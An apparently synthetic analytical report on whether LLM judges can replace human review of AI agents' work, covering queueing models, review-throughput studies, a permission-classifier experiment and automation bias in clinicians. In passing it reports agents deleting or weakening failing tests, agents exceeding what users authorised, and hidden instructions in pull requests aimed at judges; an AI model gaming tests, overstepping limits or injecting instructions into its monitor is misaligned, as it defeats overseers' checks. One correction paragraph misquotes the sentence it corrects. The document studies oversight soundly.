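# Automated judges and human review of AI agents' work: throughput, reliability and the cost of assurance

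## The case for replacing human reviewers with automated judges

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. They write software, draft reports and act on live systems, and a person usually checks their work before it takes effect. Some organisations now give that checking to a second language model, known as an LLM judge, which reads the agent's output and returns a verdict. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report that such judges are "touted as the only way to scale agentic system throughput", because workflows stall while they wait for human review. They do not say who makes this claim, and they do not endorse it. They think judges need far more traceable metrics before anyone relies on them in safety-critical work.

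Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Agents produce work faster than people can review it.
2. The slowest stage of a workflow sets the pace of the whole.
3. Judges are cheap, and many copies can run at once.
4. Judges are at least as reliable as the human review they replace.

Suppose that agents open 100 pull requests a day (proposed code changes that are reviewed before being merged), and that five human reviewers can each read eight a day. Forty changes are reviewed and the other sixty join a queue. Faster agents would make the queue longer, but an automated judge that could read all 100 would remove it.

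The first three premises concern speed, and a script that approved every pull request unread would satisfy them at lower cost than any judge. The fourth premise, reliability, distinguishes the judge from the script. It is an empirical claim that could hold for routine dependency updates but not for anaesthetic plans, or for one model but not its successor. None of the four premises supports the further claim, implied by the word "only", that more reviewers, smaller changes or better tests could not also relieve the queue.

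### Verdicts, gates and errors

An LLM judge receives another system's output or proposed action, along with instructions on what to look for and sometimes supporting material, such as a reference answer, a test log or the source documents. Its verdict can be a score (82 out of 100), a label (approve or block) or a comparison (draft A is better than draft B). A comparison is useful for ranking, but the better of two drafts may still be faulty. To hold work back, an organisation has to put the judge at a gate, a point in a workflow where a person or system accepts, blocks or redirects each item. In human-in-the-loop review, nothing passes the gate until a person approves it. If a judge that returns scores takes over, somebody must also choose the passing score.

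Any reviewer, human or automated, has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer blocks or flags. If 100 of 1,000 changes contain a fault, a judge with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10% lets 20 faulty changes through and blocks 90 sound ones, so it is right 89% of the time. A script that approves everything is right 90% of the time on the same changes, but misses every fault. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can do a reviewer's job, particularly where faults are rare.

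Developers use many automated judges only to grade finished outputs, for instance to compare two versions of an agent over several thousand tasks. A wrong verdict there distorts a measurement. Other judges replace a person by deciding during operation whether a change merges or a command runs. Their verdicts have direct consequences, which nobody may be able to reverse if a command deletes a database or makes a payment. Good results in grading do not simply carry over to this second use, because a judge may rank two agents correctly on average and still approve one harmful change.

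Where such a mistake could injure someone, the organisation needs assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers usually present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Clegg and colleagues argue that safety must be shown at the points in a process where a human or machine evaluates the output. In their view, the maker of a medical tool cannot show that it is safe by quoting a model's general benchmark results, because those results do not reflect the context in which an error would do harm. Their test case is an automated judge that checks risk assessments before anaesthesia.

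### The evidence for the reliability premise

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest academic case for removing mandatory human review. Earlier research ascribes four goals to code review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of its codebase. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents serve each of these goals "at least as well as human reviewers", at lower cost. He adds that the common compromise, in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it, is unstable, since reviewers cannot keep up and end up approving code because it looks right and the tests pass.

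Monperrus presents no new experiment, so his case rests on the studies he cites. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects, the best agents went from resolving under 2% of tasks to more than 70% by late 2025. But SWE-bench tests writing fixes for problems that have already been described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. Two other studies, from 2022 and 2023, do examine review. Monperrus reads one as showing that a model's comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers on a significant fraction of the test set, and the other as showing that automated review finds the same categories of defect that people look for. As he reports them, neither result gives the share of defects missed, and a judge could find some defects in every category while missing most of them.

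He also argues that human review sets a low standard for a judge to match. He cites research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", in the sense of deep errors of logic, and that their value lies mostly elsewhere. This reasoning seems to me to work for ordinary software, where the alternative to a judge is an overworked colleague skimming the change. It carries less weight where an error could hurt someone, because a judge that only matches human review could still miss serious errors.

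*Correction: in the paragraph above, the garbled sentence beginning "This seems to me-free reasoning" should read "That reasoning works for ordinary software, where the alternative to a judge is an overworked colleague skimming the change."*

Clegg and colleagues challenge the premise, citing studies in healthcare and safety assurance that found low reliability wherever the judging required domain expertise. In one study of nuclear medicine questions, an automated judge's scores correlated only modestly with those of radiologists. They also cite a study in which the best models reportedly outperformed clinicians at spotting safety-relevant exchanges in 240 patient dialogues. Most of the good results they found come from classification tasks like this one, where the input contains all the information needed. Judges do worse when the danger comes from something the agent left out.

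### Removing the reviewer

Some companies have already acted on this argument. StrongDM, which makes security infrastructure, set up a team in July 2025 whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes the result. Early on, agents wrote code that passed ordinary tests trivially, so the team replaced the tests with scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do and are often stored outside the codebase. An LLM judge estimates what fraction of the observed runs would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira.

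McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but he gives no defect rates, so it is unclear how many faults get through. Automated judges may also be less cheap than assumed. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage, or $250,000 over 250 working days, though that covers writing the code as well as checking it.

Willison (2026), a software developer who had seen the team's work, places it at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where no human looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the rule inverts the way people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a milder arrangement in which people may review pull requests but do not have to, and the coding agent revises its work until all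 the agent reviewers approve it.

Monperrus does not go as far as StrongDM's rule. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the judge inside a pull request, and that no complete defence exists. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several independent judges to agree, which helps only to the extent that they miss different defects.

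### Requiring a person

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, takes the opposite view. It calls for a developer to explicitly approve any AI-generated code before it merges, and warns against treating an AI's approval as a substitute. This is largely because a tool cannot be held responsible for the code, so a developer who has read and understood it must be. Agents also sometimes delete or weaken failing tests, so a passing test suite from the agent that wrote the code offers no independent assurance.

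*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) says that OWASP and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux distribution, both require human review of every pull request. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) is looser. In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals, rejected an outright ban on AI-written contributions, and adopted a statement that contributors are expected to "understand, review, test" AI output before they submit it. The statement does not require review by anyone other than the contributor. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that human review is the step that breaks down when volume rises.

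Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that difficulty but still want to keep human reviewers. They argue that someone has to assess an agent's actions as they happen, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. They also warn that long use of automation wears down the attention and skill this requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They recommend better support for reviewers, including deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation and practice that preserves skill.

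Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Monperrus less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both papers describe reviewers who approve work without properly examining it. Monperrus takes this as a reason to replace them, while Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of the tools and think better design can fix much of the problem. The choice between these positions depends in large part on whether a well-supported reviewer can catch more errors than an automated judge at the volumes agents produce, which neither paper measures.

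### Keeping people for selected concerns

Others take a middle position and would reserve human review for the changes where it matters most. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount of review depends on what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A prototype with no users therefore needs less review than a ten-year-old business system. He uses agents to sort the pull requests to his own projects.

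Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% said that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. But developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This weakens the claim that judges remove the bottleneck but does not refute it, because the data are self-reported and work reviewed with an AI assistant still has to wait for a human. The strategies that developers rated most helpful included better organisational support for review and having authors run an AI check before asking a colleague to look, which suggests that there are other ways to relieve the pressure.

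In a study of public GitHub projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. On that measure, developers were returning to human review. But the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether Agarwal and colleagues classify that developer as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

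## How human review limits what agents can deliver

In the earlier example of five reviewers, the queue grows by sixty pull requests a day and reaches 1,200 after twenty working days. In general, if *a* items arrive each day and *c* reviewers can each handle *m* a day, the team can review *cm* items a day. When *a* exceeds *cm*, the backlog grows by *a − cm* items a day. Faster agents raise *a* but not *cm*. If a person must approve every item, the team can deliver at most *cm* items a day.

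Waiting times climb well before the team reaches that limit. Pull requests tend to arrive in bunches, and some take much longer to read than others. When several come at once, most of them wait. When none come, the reviewer sits idle and cannot save the spare hour for the next rush. Queueing theory has a formula for the simplest case, a single reviewer with random arrivals and random review times:

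W = 1 / (m − a)

Here W is the average time in days from submission to finished review, and the formula holds only while *a* is below *m*. For a reviewer who can handle eight items a day, it gives these values:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to finished review | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | a quarter of a day | 1 |
| 6 | 75% | half a day | 3 |
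| 7 | 88% | 1 day | 7 |
| 7.5 | 94% | 2 days | 15 |
| 7.9 | 99% | 10 days | 79 |

Ten reviewers who share one queue do better than this, because a free colleague can take the next item while someone else works through a long one. If they can handle 80 items a day between them and receive 70, the version of the formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about half an hour before a review begins, assuming an eight-hour day. At 78 items the wait is more than three and a half hours, and at 79 it is most of a working day. A small increase in volume can therefore cause long delays for a team working close to its limit.

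Suppose this team of ten adopts coding agents. Arrivals grow 3.1-fold, from 70 to 217 pull requests a day, and the team increases its reviewers 1.5-fold, to fifteen. At a limit of eight a day each, which allows an hour per pull request, fifteen reviewers can handle 120. Either the other 97 go unreviewed each day, or each reviewer takes on about 14.5, roughly double the old load of 7, and has 33 minutes for each. If the team does neither, it has a backlog of 1,940 after twenty working days, and a new pull request waits about sixteen days for review. Reviewing everything at the old pace would take 28 reviewers.

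### A company that doubled its pull requests

Those growth rates come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mid-sized business software firm with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The firm did not cap developers' spending on AI tools. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used which AI tools and when.

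The study estimated the effect of AI on output using staggered difference-in-differences. Developers took up the tools in different months. For each one, the researchers compared monthly pull requests after the first use of AI with the same person's earlier count, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes stable differences between developers and the effects of firm-wide events such as holidays. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because they chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

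The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. With strict controls for calendar month, He and colleagues estimated the within-developer gain at 1.46 times by April 2026. Estimates of the average effect across all months after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

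The figures on review need more caution. They are trends for the firm as a whole, with no comparison group, so they describe what accompanied the use of AI and cannot establish what it caused. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Over the same period, the way the firm reviewed changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
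|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their share, because the total was also growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the firm handled about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. That 1.7-fold increase is fairly close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Consistent with this, records of individual reviewers show that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment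 roughly doubled.

So each person's capacity for substantive review hardly changed, which roughly matches the formula's assumption that *m* is fixed. The firm handled the remaining changes by letting some skip human review and approving others without comment, a combination of the two outcomes in the worked example. Some reviewers will have read a change closely and found nothing to say, so an approval without comment does not prove carelessness.

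Delays fit the same account. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first commit to merge. It climbed through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For pull requests that received a substantive human review, it rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because the firm sent a much smaller share of its changes through substantive human review and, late in the period, began to let some pull requests through on automated approval.

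Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those the firm had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This seems more likely to be because reviewers spent extra time on AI-authored work, on which they left about 9% more comments, than because of a general backlog. He and colleagues attribute the gap to the bottleneck expected when writing speeds up and reviewing does not, but a shared queue should delay both kinds of change alike. If reviewers do spend longer on AI-authored changes, *m* falls as *a* rises, and the queue is worse than the number of pull requests would suggest.

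### What stable merge and revert rates leave out

The firm's basic quality measures hardly changed over this period. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. In the week after an AI-authored change merged, its developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, and also about five points more likely to open a new feature there. These developers therefore seem to have been more active in general, rather than fixing problems caused by the AI-authored changes.

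He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence about the miss rate. A high merge rate means little once review has become more lenient, and reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo rather than patch. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, and their share of pull requests fell only because other pull requests rose faster.

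The growth in bug fixes is similarly hard to interpret. By April 2026 the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features and 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers did not have the firm's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones that agents had introduced. They also had no incident records or measure of maintainability. Code with an undiscovered security hole would count as a success on every measure they had.

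### Reviewers who use AI still struggle to keep up

Newman and colleagues found no evidence that developers who use automated review have an easier time keeping up with their review queue. They asked roughly 40% of their respondents about the difficulties of review and compared the answers with four measures of exposure to AI review: whether and how often developers used it, and whether and how often they saw AI-generated comments on the pull requests they reviewed. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who had not (r = 0.16).

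The most likely explanation is that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. One interviewee said he wrote his review agent after realising he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish this from the possibility that AI review adds to the burden. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. It is also hard to compare reviewers with and without experience of AI review, because 82% of respondents had used AI for review and 93% had seen comments from a review bot.

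Among the same respondents, 68% of those asked said that AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said slower. Yet 56% said that keeping up with review had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Both can be true if *m* has risen but *a* has risen more. Reviewers also spend some of the time saved checking AI feedback, which 28% said was hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

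The difference from He and colleagues' firm is probably due largely to how people used the tools. At that firm, automated review increasingly replaced human review, so fewer items entered the queue for a person to review. Most of Newman and colleagues' respondents kept reviewing and used AI to help. AI explained pull requests to 79% of them and drafted comments for somewhat under half, who then selected or edited the drafts.

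Teams had also tried to shorten the queue without handing over the decision. About 41% of respondents had seen teams require that a change be ready, for example with a passing build, before its author requested review. About 31% had seen more people or hours assigned to reviewing, and 18% had seen limits on the size or complexity of a pull request. In the formula, these measures raise *c* or *m*, or keep unready items out of *a*. Newman and colleagues recorded which strategies developers found helpful, but did not measure whether any strategy shortened a queue.

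A commercial survey offers similar but weaker evidence. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38% said review cycles had slowed since AI tools arrived, and 25% said they had sped up. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and so has an interest in the 45% figure being high.

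The survey also suggests that few companies could tell whether faster review was letting more defects reach production. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked such defects, while 30% said theirs tracked how many tokens their AI tools consume.

### From pull requests to released software

A merged pull request is still some way from software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives the journey. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting code, and matched each person who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI in private. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from code completion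 to agents that work alone:

| Measure of activity | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Much of the increase in output is lost before review. The number of lines of code rises 17-fold but the number of pull requests only 2.5-fold, and a pull request is counted as soon as a developer or an agent opens it. Review contributes to the later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, along with testing, packaging and deciding what is worth shipping. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks in general and do not estimate how much of it is due to review.

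The release figure has weaknesses too. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tools, and only their public projects. It also counts releases regardless of what they contain. If a team goes from ten changes in a single monthly release to twenty-five, it delivers more software but the count stays the same.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is well above 1, plentiful code can largely replace human effort. If σ is zero, code cannot replace effort at all, and output equals whichever input is scarcer, as with the hard limit *cm* in the queue. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is fairly close to the hard limit.

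When the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming work rather than on the effort people add. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3, and we set θ to 0.5 for illustration. If agents multiply the incoming work by 2.5, the next stage's output rises by 23%. Even an unlimited increase in incoming work would raise output by only 26%. Once agents are producing two or three times as much, writing faster adds almost nothing unless the next stage is also expanded.

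### How much a shorter queue would add

None of these studies isolates the effect of removing the review queue, but together they allow a rough estimate. If the firm studied by He and colleagues had kept its review coverage and load per reviewer unchanged, its pull request volume could have grown about 1.5 times, in line with the number of reviewers, but it grew 3.1 times. Automated and thinner review therefore allowed up to twice as many pull requests as the old arrangement would have. This is an upper bound because the reviewers may have had time to spare at the start. The firm was also unusually well placed to gain from AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

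The gain in finished software is likely to be smaller, because the next stage also has limited capacity. In the worked example, agents produce 217 changes a day and reviewers can handle 120. Suppose the people who test and release the software can handle 140. A judge that removed the review queue would raise delivery from 120 to 140 changes a day, an increase of 17%. The other 77 would pile up at testing and release, and faster or cheaper judging would not reduce that backlog.

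Demirer and colleagues' formula gives a similar result. Suppose one more human stage follows review, with θ again at 0.5 for both, and agents multiply incoming pull requests by 2.5. With human effort fixed at both stages, final output rises by only 9%. If a judge made review capacity unlimited, output would rise by 25%, close to the 26% ceiling that the last stage imposes. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that people don't move between stages. Newman and colleagues' median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, and an organisation that freed those hours could move some of them to the next bottleneck.

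For some work, the review queue was not the main constraint. He and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories the firm had created since 2022. In older repositories the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Where agents barely speed up writing code, they add little to the review queue, so removing the queue would release little extra output.

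In some organisations, the constraint may come earlier, in deciding what to build. Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* (2026), a software vendor's survey of more than 1,000 professionals, lists planning as a new bottleneck alongside testing, review, and releasing and monitoring software. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". He sells review tools, but Newman and colleagues' respondents described something similar. Of these, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and about a quarter said that at least half the time they came across pull requests for something unimportant or unnecessary. An organisation that speeds up review without restoring the earlier filter will also deliver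 more unimportant or unnecessary work.

The last constraint is demand. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The researchers cannot say whether the additional applications are poor or people have not found them yet, but a shorter review queue would not have fixed either problem.

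## How much human reviewers catch

An automated judge has to do at least as well as the reviewers it replaces. "Human review" covers two very different activities. In nominal review, a person must approve each item, but nobody knows whether they examined it. In careful review, the person has the time and knowledge to work out what the item would do and compare that with the request. Approval records look the same in either case, as with the silent approvals at He and colleagues' firm. Researchers usually measure what reviewers catch by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers stop.

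### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, for new sessions on its individual and team plans, Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a classifier, an LLM judge that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two arrangements.

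A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked.

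The miss rates were therefore about 86% for people and 11% for the classifier. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue could explain this decline but only a small part of the misses overall, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic also does not report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If hastier testers got through more prompts, some of the decline reflects their haste rather than fatigue.

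The company had an interest in the result. Cat Wu, who works there, had already said in a conversation Willison hosted shortly before publication that the main risks under the classifier were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This interest doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but an independent replication would be very useful.

The testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because they were in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose. A developer whose production database was at stake might read more closely. On the other hand, being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Laboratory work on rewards suggests that higher stakes have a limited effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared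 had a stronger effect than the size of its reward.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the same sessions, and a reviewer who blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, offers some reassurance about the classifier, reporting a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's own employees. It also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Such cases are harder for anyone to judge than a plainly dangerous command, because the danger depends on what the user meant.

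The experiment is strong evidence that nominal review of command prompts catches very little. It is much weaker evidence about careful review, or about review of pull requests and reports, which take minutes or hours to read. Anthropic accepts the first limit. The earlier article calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully, and the August announcement still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

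### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous commands people miss. If ten prompts in 10,000 are dangerous, a user who rejects 300 has a 97% approval rate whether those 300 include all ten or none.

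The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan describes in prose what the agent intends to do, and users see it once, before the work starts, when they have an opinion about what the agent should do. The two rejection rates show that developers who approve commands with little scrutiny will still refuse an agent when they can understand the decision and care about it. They do not show that users detect thirteen times as many faults in plans, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach.

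Many users had reduced the number of permission prompts on their own. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions by then began with permission checks bypassed, so without a classifier those sessions would have had no review.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that allow the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Using real sessions avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work. The percentages also do not measure the rate of harm in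 ordinary use, because the sample contains only flagged sessions.

### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists have studied the same failure in people who search luggage for weapons and scans for tumours. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often the target appeared. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the items contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that training does not remove the effect and that researchers have since found it in radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, so the 86% among Anthropic's testers is high but has precedents.

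The leading explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. They answer faster and miss things in the parts of the image they didn't inspect. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. A developer who expects another harmless command could similarly stop reading a long command before reaching the dangerous part.

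Rarity probably does not explain all of Anthropic's result. The searchers in the 2005 experiment knew what they were looking for and still caught 70% of the rarest targets. Anthropic's testers were trying to get through coding tasks, and nobody had told them that their responses to the prompts were what mattered. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people become complacent about an automated system when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with it for attention. Those conditions also apply to someone who approves an agent's commands while thinking about the feature it is building.

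Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Benjamin Clegg and colleagues separate the two by the kind of error the machine makes. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, while complacency leads them to overlook a problem because the machine gave no advice. In code review, a developer might accept an agent's mistaken statement that a change is safe, or might not look for a security hole because the scanner raised no warning. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct behaviour, and a developer is likely to meet an agent's first serious mistake after a similar run.

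The decline over a session may only superficially resemble a third effect, the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used brief signals, which a watcher can miss by looking away, whereas a scan stays in front of the radiologist until they move on. Permission prompts and pull requests also stay available until the reviewer responds. After fifty harmless prompts in a row, the testers may simply have come to expect another, in which case the rarity of harmful prompts caused the decline and a rest break would do little good.

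### Professionals checking a model's work

Doctors provide the best recent evidence on people who have the expertise to check a model and a reason to use it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

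That system was a simulation, and language models give reasons as well as ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

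Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did no damage in the three unaltered cases, the loss in the other three was about twice that, or 28 points. But the trial had no comparison group without access to the model's recommendations, so some of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group never received, which cannot be separated from harm done by the bad advice.

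Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include an unaided group. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 real cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, mistakes included. The share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists went along with depended heavily on the format:

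| What the radiologist saw | How often the model was right | Wrong diagnoses the radiologist repeated |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% (first on the list) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those who worked alone. But they repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the table offers little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help physicians spot the model's errors. The figures are also based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, not always from the same cases, so the poor result for ranked lists may partly reflect which cases the model got wrong.

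A doctor who repeats a model's error was not necessarily misled by it, since the doctor may make the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations. The software generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in a randomly chosen share. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the software. Still, the 38.8% figure suggests that much apparent deference to a model may come from difficult cases that doctor and model both get wrong.

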